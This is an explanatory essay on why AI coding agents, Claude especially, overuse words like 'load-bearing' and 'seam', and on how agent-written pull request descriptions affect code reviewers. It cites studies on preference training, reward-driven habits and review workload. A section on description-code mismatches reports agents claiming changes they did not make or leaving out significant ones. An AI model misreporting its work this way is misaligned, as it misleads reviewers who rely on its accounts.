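A coding agent sends its model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the agent's maker. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, so people can extract and read its instructions. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* had 515 separate pieces by June 2026, many of which Claude Code uses only in particular situations.

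At least one piece contained "load-bearing". On April 2, 2026, *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* (roman01la, 2026) quoted a rule for subagents to include code snippets "only when the exact text is load-bearing". The main agent starts subagents to do part of a job and report back.

Models tend to repeat words from the text they are given, so the rule could have had some effect. According to a reply from the Claude Code team in issue 53454 on Claude Code's tracker, the practical fix on the team's side would be to use the term less in the built-in prompts. The reader who quoted the reply thought Claude had written it and wasn't sure it was a commitment. Anthropic had also changed the system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, so it does use prompts to adjust Claude's style.

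But the rule is unlikely to be the main cause. It covers reports from subagents, while the complaints are about Claude's writing in general. The user who counted "load-bearing" found it 24 times as often in Opus 4.7's output as in Opus 4.6's, and if both models ran with the same rule, the difference must come from the models. Codex doesn't use Claude Code's prompt. And a rule containing one of the words doesn't explain "plainly" or "quietly".

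In July 2026, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). This change looks like a natural experiment. The article is dated July 24, but Willison had already mentioned the cut on July 21, so nearly all of Abraham's last four weeks, which began on July 20, came after it. In those weeks, the AI-linked group still contained about 45% of descriptions.

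This suggests that most of the vocabulary didn't depend on the deleted text. It doesn't rule the prompt out, because many programmers may still have been using older models with the longer prompt, and the remaining fifth may include the rule about snippets. The new models were also trained differently, so a change in their wording could have come from either the training or the shorter prompt. Anthropic reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but those don't measure word choice.

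One of the new instructions could even help the vocabulary spread, because it requires Claude to write code that matches the comments, naming and idiom of the code around it. If an agent has already filled a project's comments with "seams", following the instruction would mean using the word again.

A proper experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without the word in its prompt. roman01la's script replaces the rule, but it also makes ten other changes, and its published test compared only the code from one task. At 12 uses per 10,000 words, 100,000 words of output would contain about 120 uses of "load-bearing". A drop to 60 after removing the rule would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

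Asking Claude is much less reliable. When one reader told it to avoid "load-bearing", Claude replied that it had been instructed to flag "something load-bearing". The word was in the published prompts, but the rule that roman01la quoted is about when to include code. A model can read its system prompt, even if it misreports what is there, but it has no such record of its training. Claude can name Feathers's book when asked about "seam", but that shows only that it has learned about the book. Its habit of using the word could have come from somewhere else.

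### Rewards during training

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. Its makers then train it further by rewarding some outputs over others. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to write more like the answers they prefer.

The linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher of science Zina Ward studied whether this could explain "delve", which became notorious in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, they identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused and that were becoming more common in abstracts. Their comparisons pointed to preference training, but Wu and colleagues consider the exact mechanism unsettled.

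Juzek and Ward tested the idea more directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), using Meta's Llama, which is available with and without the training on human feedback. They found the words that the version trained on feedback used much more, including 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI. They then showed that people preferred texts with many of these words to texts with fewer.

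So preference training can make a model use a word unusually often without anyone asking for it. Whether it did so for "load-bearing" is unknown, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release versions from before this training. People's preferences could still produce a word that programmers hate, because a person comparing two answers sees it once and may find it precise, while a programmer may see it many times a week.

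A reward can also create a habit that has little to do with general taste. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that 66.7% of these mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses.

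OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without that personality.

This is the strongest evidence for how such a habit can start, though it concerns another company's model. It also explains the sudden change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 better than a prompt does, since both models may have shared the same prompt. Anthropic could check this by repeating the comparison with "load-bearing" in place of "goblin".

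### Training on AI-written text

Mentions of goblins also spread through training data. OpenAI found many of them in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, because models had written some of those examples. A reward makes a word more common in one model's answers, the company trains on some of those answers, and the next model becomes more likely to use the word even without the reward. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.5 still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

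Several of Abraham's readers suspected a larger version of this, in which agents fill the internet with their writing and new models learn from it. The vocabulary can't have begun that way, because models had very little public writing of this kind to learn from at the start of 2025. They could have learned it from GitHub later, after agents had made it common.

Training on another company's output could also explain why Codex uses some of the words Claude uses often. But similar training rewards would have the same effect, and nobody has shown which happened. Wu and colleagues describe the same guess about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose users complained of invented expressions and convoluted prose, but they call it speculative.

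Marker words in Korean abstracts have changed over time, which suggests that new training often replaces the marker words of earlier models. If models only copied their predecessors, each generation would probably use the previous generation's marker words even more.

### Watermarking

Some readers blamed watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in AI text so that software can recognise it. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce.

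The dates don't fit the idea that watermarking produced these words. On August 27, 2026, Gruber wrote that Anthropic had said Claude was "going to start using" SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking method. By then the AI-linked group had already reached 45%, and people had been complaining about "load-bearing" since April. One reader claimed that an early version of the watermark had shipped with the Claude 5 models, but offered no evidence, and the complaints about Opus 4.7 came before those models.

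The method is also badly suited to producing a catchphrase. The words that SynthID-Text favours depend on the words just before them, so it might favour "load-bearing" over "essential" in one sentence and the reverse in the next. Gruber does cite an admission in Google's paper that the method can make different answers to the same prompt more alike. Once Claude uses the watermark, its writing might become slightly more repetitive, but that wouldn't explain why it repeats the word "seam" in particular.

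### Whether people are picking up the words

One reader said their company now uses "seam" to describe people's roles. Another had noticed themselves using Claude's words in conversation. If this is common, people could have written some of the pull request descriptions in the AI-linked group without AI.

Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted AI's vocabulary, because they may have pasted the words from an AI. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI overuses had become more common in news writing in 26 of the 34 languages, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, but journalists could have used AI for some of those articles. Pull requests have the same problem. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the ones AIDev labels as human disclose an agent's help.

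Unscripted speech is better evidence. Yakura and colleagues found more AI-associated words in academic talks in 2024, but speakers often write talks in advance and may use AI to do it. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore used conversational podcasts about science and technology. They collected 1,326 episodes from 17 podcasts, with about 11 million words each from before and after 2022. Each podcast contributed the same number of episodes to both periods.

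The podcast study started with 34 words that had become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. Twenty of them occurred in the podcasts, where 14 became more common and six became less common. On a weighted average, the 20 words rose by about 23%, too much for chance to be a likely explanation. For comparison, 87 synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" rose by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

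| Word | Uses per million, before 2022 | Uses per million, after 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% |

The evidence for any single word is weak. "Delve" rose from about 31 uses to about 50, but Anderson and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant. "Crucial" and "realm", which AI also overuses, fell significantly.

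Some of the rise may come from what the speakers were discussing. Technology podcasts covered AI heavily after 2022, and researchers often discuss how to "align" it with human values. By the study's weights, leaving out "align" would lower the average rise only to about 22%, but the change in topic may have affected other words too. The study also matched the number of episodes but not their length. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so his guests' vocabulary counts for more in the second period.

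Even if the whole 23% rise comes from people adopting AI's words, it is tiny beside the change on GitHub. If 1% of human descriptions were in the AI-linked group at the start of 2025, a 23% rise would make that 1.2%, which barely changes the estimate of how many descriptions AI wrote. Programmers might adopt words much faster than podcast guests, since many of them read an agent's writing all day, but nobody has measured this.

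If people quickly adopted AI's vocabulary in their own writing, the words would be weaker evidence that AI had written a particular text, though they would still show AI's influence on how people write. For example, if a tenth of human-written pull request descriptions came to resemble Claude's, the AI-linked group would keep growing even if AI wrote no more than before.

A podcast study of "load-bearing" would need to be larger than the existing one. If speakers used the word once per million words, 11 million words would contain about 11 uses. Even if usage doubled to 22, chance could occasionally produce a difference that large. Recordings of programmers discussing code would probably contain the word more often, and researchers could compare teams that use agents heavily with teams that don't.

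Several readers, by contrast, said they now reword their own sentences to avoid sounding like Claude. If programmers do this in pull requests, fewer human-written descriptions will land in the AI-linked group, and the words will be a better sign of AI writing for a while. But people can also remove these words from Claude's drafts, which would leave more AI-written descriptions outside the group.

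## What the change means for people who review code

The new vocabulary matters most to reviewers, who often read a pull request's description before its code. A good description explains what changed and what to check. It also gives the reason for the change, such as a user's complaint, which the code doesn't show. For the calendar fix, the developer might write that users in New Zealand saw the wrong day because the program used London time, and ask the reviewer to look closely at the night the clocks change.

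People also read descriptions long after the code is merged. Someone who finds an odd line three years later can look up the pull request that added it. By then the author may have left, and the description may be the only record of why the line is there.

### Whether descriptions help in practice

In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) listed eight things that guides for programmers recommend including in a pull request description, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code and the kind of feedback the author wants. They used an AI model to look for six of these in 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed each pull request, and the data ends in 2019, before AI wrote descriptions.

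Most of the six had little connection with how the review went. The clearest exception was asking for a particular kind of feedback, which was associated with 64–72% higher odds of merging. Explaining the code was associated with 12–20% higher odds. For a project that merges 80% of its pull requests, 72% higher odds would mean merging about 87%, and 20% higher odds about 83%. Authors who ask for feedback may be more committed to getting their change accepted, so the request may have less effect than these figures suggest.

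Stating the purpose made almost no difference to merging, although most of the 57 developers the researchers surveyed considered it important in most pull requests. Both results can be right, because a merge rate doesn't measure how well the reviewer understood the change or whether the description helped anyone later. The study couldn't test the value of saying why a change was needed. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand, only 30% of those the model had labelled as giving a reason did so, and they dropped that item.

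### The case for the new style and the case against it

Supporters of agent-written descriptions can point out that the usual alternative was a poor description or none. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite earlier research in which 34% of pull requests had no description. In their own data, they found that people who had already contributed a lot to a project were less likely to write one, though these people often know the most about it. An agent will write three paragraphs in ordinary English for every change.

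The extra reading can also take little time. Suppose an AI-linked description has 240 words and an older one 90, as the rough estimate from Abraham's word counts suggests. At 240 words a minute, the longer one takes about 38 seconds more to read. If a missing explanation would take a later maintainer half an hour to work out, the longer description is worth reading even if it prevents that only once in 48 readings. A few unfamiliar words add little to the reading time, since a programmer has to learn what "seam" means only once.

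Critics would reply that this assumes the description contains the explanation. An agent can read the code, but it may have no record of which customer complained or what the team tried last year, so it can fill 240 words by restating the code. If the description calls a "seam" "load-bearing" without saying what depends on it, the reviewer has to read the description and then work that out from the code anyway. One of Abraham's readers had often seen AI-written plans that looked thorough at a glance but made no sense on a closer reading.

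A fluent description also used to be some evidence that its author understood the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has made this evidence nearly worthless, because anyone can now produce a fluent description of code they haven't read. Reviewers get more text but learn less from it about whether anyone has checked the work. One reviewer surveyed for the paper called it unfair and unsustainable to save the author ten minutes by taking an hour of the reviewer's time.

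Several studies are relevant to this disagreement, but none measures the effect of the AI-linked vocabulary itself. Measuring it would require describing the same code change both with and without that vocabulary.

### How reviewers respond to agents' descriptions

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered largely AI-written. When asked what made them postpone or skip such a pull request, 64.9% chose a vague or generic AI-generated description, compared with 51.0% each for very large changes and missing tests. Before starting a review, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and only passing tests were chosen more often.

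The survey is good evidence that reviewers dislike vague descriptions, but the answer option combined vagueness with AI authorship, so we can't tell how much each matters. The answers are also self-reported and may not match what reviewers actually do. The complaint wasn't universal, since some respondents said experienced developers who used AI submitted very well-prepared pull requests.

Reviewers trusted AI least when they had to rely on a claim about the code. If a person reorganised code in a way described as leaving the program's behaviour unchanged, and it passed the automatic tests, 52.3% of respondents said they would probably accept it. Only 19.7% said they would probably accept an AI-generated reorganisation without further explanation from a person. Rahman and colleagues treat this gap as an upper limit, partly because everyone answered the question about human work first.

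Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the descriptions and outcomes of 33,596 pull requests by five agents.

| Agent | Style of its descriptions | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 2 hours |
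| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | Long, with many blocks of code | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The researchers suggest a clear structure may help reviewers work faster. The table is consistent with that idea, but a median of one minute is too short for much reading. Many people who merged Codex's work had probably checked it before the pull request existed. The agents also worked on different tasks in different projects, and only 22% of the pull requests received any comment from a reviewer.

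The tone of reviewers' comments was a poor predictor of whether a pull request was merged. Cursor's pull requests drew the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate, and many negative comments in the study were about presentation. Claude Code's pull requests drew the longest comments and the largest share of positive ones. But the data comes from AIDev, which ends in summer 2025, so these comments are reactions to Claude's older style.

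### Whether the descriptions match the code

A description can be easy to read and still be wrong. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with the changed lines of code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. One measure was based on shared words, with more weight given to rare ones. Its median was 0.094 for agents and 0.068 for people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Another measure used an AI model to compare meanings, and its median was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people.

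Agents scored slightly higher, but the measures favour descriptions that repeat the code. "Replace utc_date with local_date" shares two unusual words with the code, while "Users in New Zealand saw yesterday's date" shares almost none but tells the reviewer more. The scores for meaning are also hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts would score. Pairing each description with the code from a different pull request would show whether 0.938 is high.

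Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for serious mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by agents. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on three points:

- whether its length suits the amount of code changed (30% of the total)
- whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed (40%)
- whether its wording fits the type of task (30%)

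A total below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. For example, a description that claims new tests when no test file changed could score 0 on the second point and 1 on the others, for a total of 0.60.

The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it found only 55% of the real mismatches, and 26% of its flags were false alarms, so the true rate may be higher. The researchers also read 432 descriptions that matched the code poorly or only partly. The most common fault, in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out something significant.

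Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only eight of them accepted. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, projects accepted about 62% of the flagged ones and 82% of the others. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of Copilot's pull requests were probably unfinished.

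The study provides little evidence about Claude, because only 220 of the pull requests came from Claude Code and the method flagged two of them. The study also checks for contradictions that a program can detect, but "This seam is load-bearing" would pass all three checks whether or not anything depended on the seam.

### Who reads the descriptions

The argument about style depends on one person writing to another, but agents' pull requests often involve only one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 of these pull requests from 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. In 78.9%, the same person reviewed the agent's work and added code to it. Only 11.3% involved two or more people.

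If that one person also gave the agent its task, they already know why the change exists and gain little from a description. The description may still help someone who maintains the code later, if it includes information that isn't in the code. Private companies may work differently, and a small project may have only one person working on it.

Other agents read the descriptions too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. It found that 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but agents alone did more than half of those reviews. People took part in the recorded reviews of only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting.

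Even people who do review pull requests may use AI to help read them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If a programmer has an AI model expand a short request into three paragraphs, the reviewer can have another model summarize them.

The best evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and uses data on 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

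| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the company's AI-written descriptions averaged 240 words and the others 90, the amount of text per reviewer would have grown about fivefold, because AI wrote around 90% of the pull requests by the end. This is only an illustration, since He and colleagues didn't measure descriptions, but it shows how a style that adds 38 seconds to one review can become a burden for someone who reviews all day.

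Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after the researchers allowed for the author, the month and the size of the change. Possible reasons include unclear descriptions, harder tasks and less familiar code. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

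The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had a public target, so it may be an extreme case. But reviewers elsewhere are also writing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Since comments fell so far on both kinds, AI wording can't be the main cause, and the more likely explanation is that reviewers have too much to read.

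### What a project can do

A project can ask contributors to disclose AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About half of the policies required disclosure. They also cite research linking such policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, but projects that adopt a policy may be changing other things at the same time, so the policy may not be the only cause.

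Disclosure shows a reviewer where the text came from but doesn't make the text clearer. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure too weak on its own, and recommend that contributors also say what they revised by hand, what they tested and who will maintain the code. Honest disclosure would also supply the labelled data that Abraham lacked.

Another option is a template, a form that GitHub places in the description box. Earlier research cited by Pirouzkhah and colleagues linked templates to fewer duplicate pull requests, shorter reviews and fewer comments, but that evidence covers people filling in the form. An agent can fill in every heading with plausible text, so the template should include questions whose answers a reviewer can check, such as which command runs the new test. It could also include a question about what kind of feedback the author wants, since stating this was strongly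 associated with merging.

Projects should judge the change, not the wording of its description. Rejecting descriptions that contain "load-bearing" would catch some people who have always used the word and miss most AI writing, and detectors make too many mistakes with short texts to do much better. Rahman and colleagues' respondents preferred to look at behaviour. When they assessed newcomers who used AI, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. These signals at least concern the work, but nobody has tested whether reviewers who follow them make better decisions.

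Finally, a project can tell its agents to write plainly, usually in an instruction file that the agent reads before it starts. The obvious instruction is a list of banned words, but an agent can obey it without explaining anything more. Suppose an agent fixes the calendar program and writes:

> I left the date-handling seam alone because it is load-bearing.

With both words banned, it might write:

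> I left the date-handling boundary alone because it is critical.

The second version sounds more ordinary, but the reviewer still doesn't know which code the agent left alone or what needs it. Naming the dependency fixes both problems:

> I left local_date alone because the billing program uses it to date invoices. If it returned the date in London, invoices sent on a New Zealand morning would carry the previous day's date.

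This version is about three times as long, so asking only for shorter descriptions could make them worse. It would be better to tell the agent, "When you say that code is important, name what depends on it and what would break." The agent could still invent a dependency, but a reviewer can check by searching the billing program for "local_date".

No published evidence shows that either kind of instruction makes descriptions more useful. A team could run a small trial by having an agent describe 20 old pull requests under both instructions. For each pull request, half the reviewers would see one version and half the other, and all would answer the same question about what the change could break. Comparing their answers and the time they took would show which instruction helps. Adding a third version that keeps the agent's usual "seams" and "load-bearing" parts would begin to measure how much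 the vocabulary itself slows reviewers or worsens their answers.
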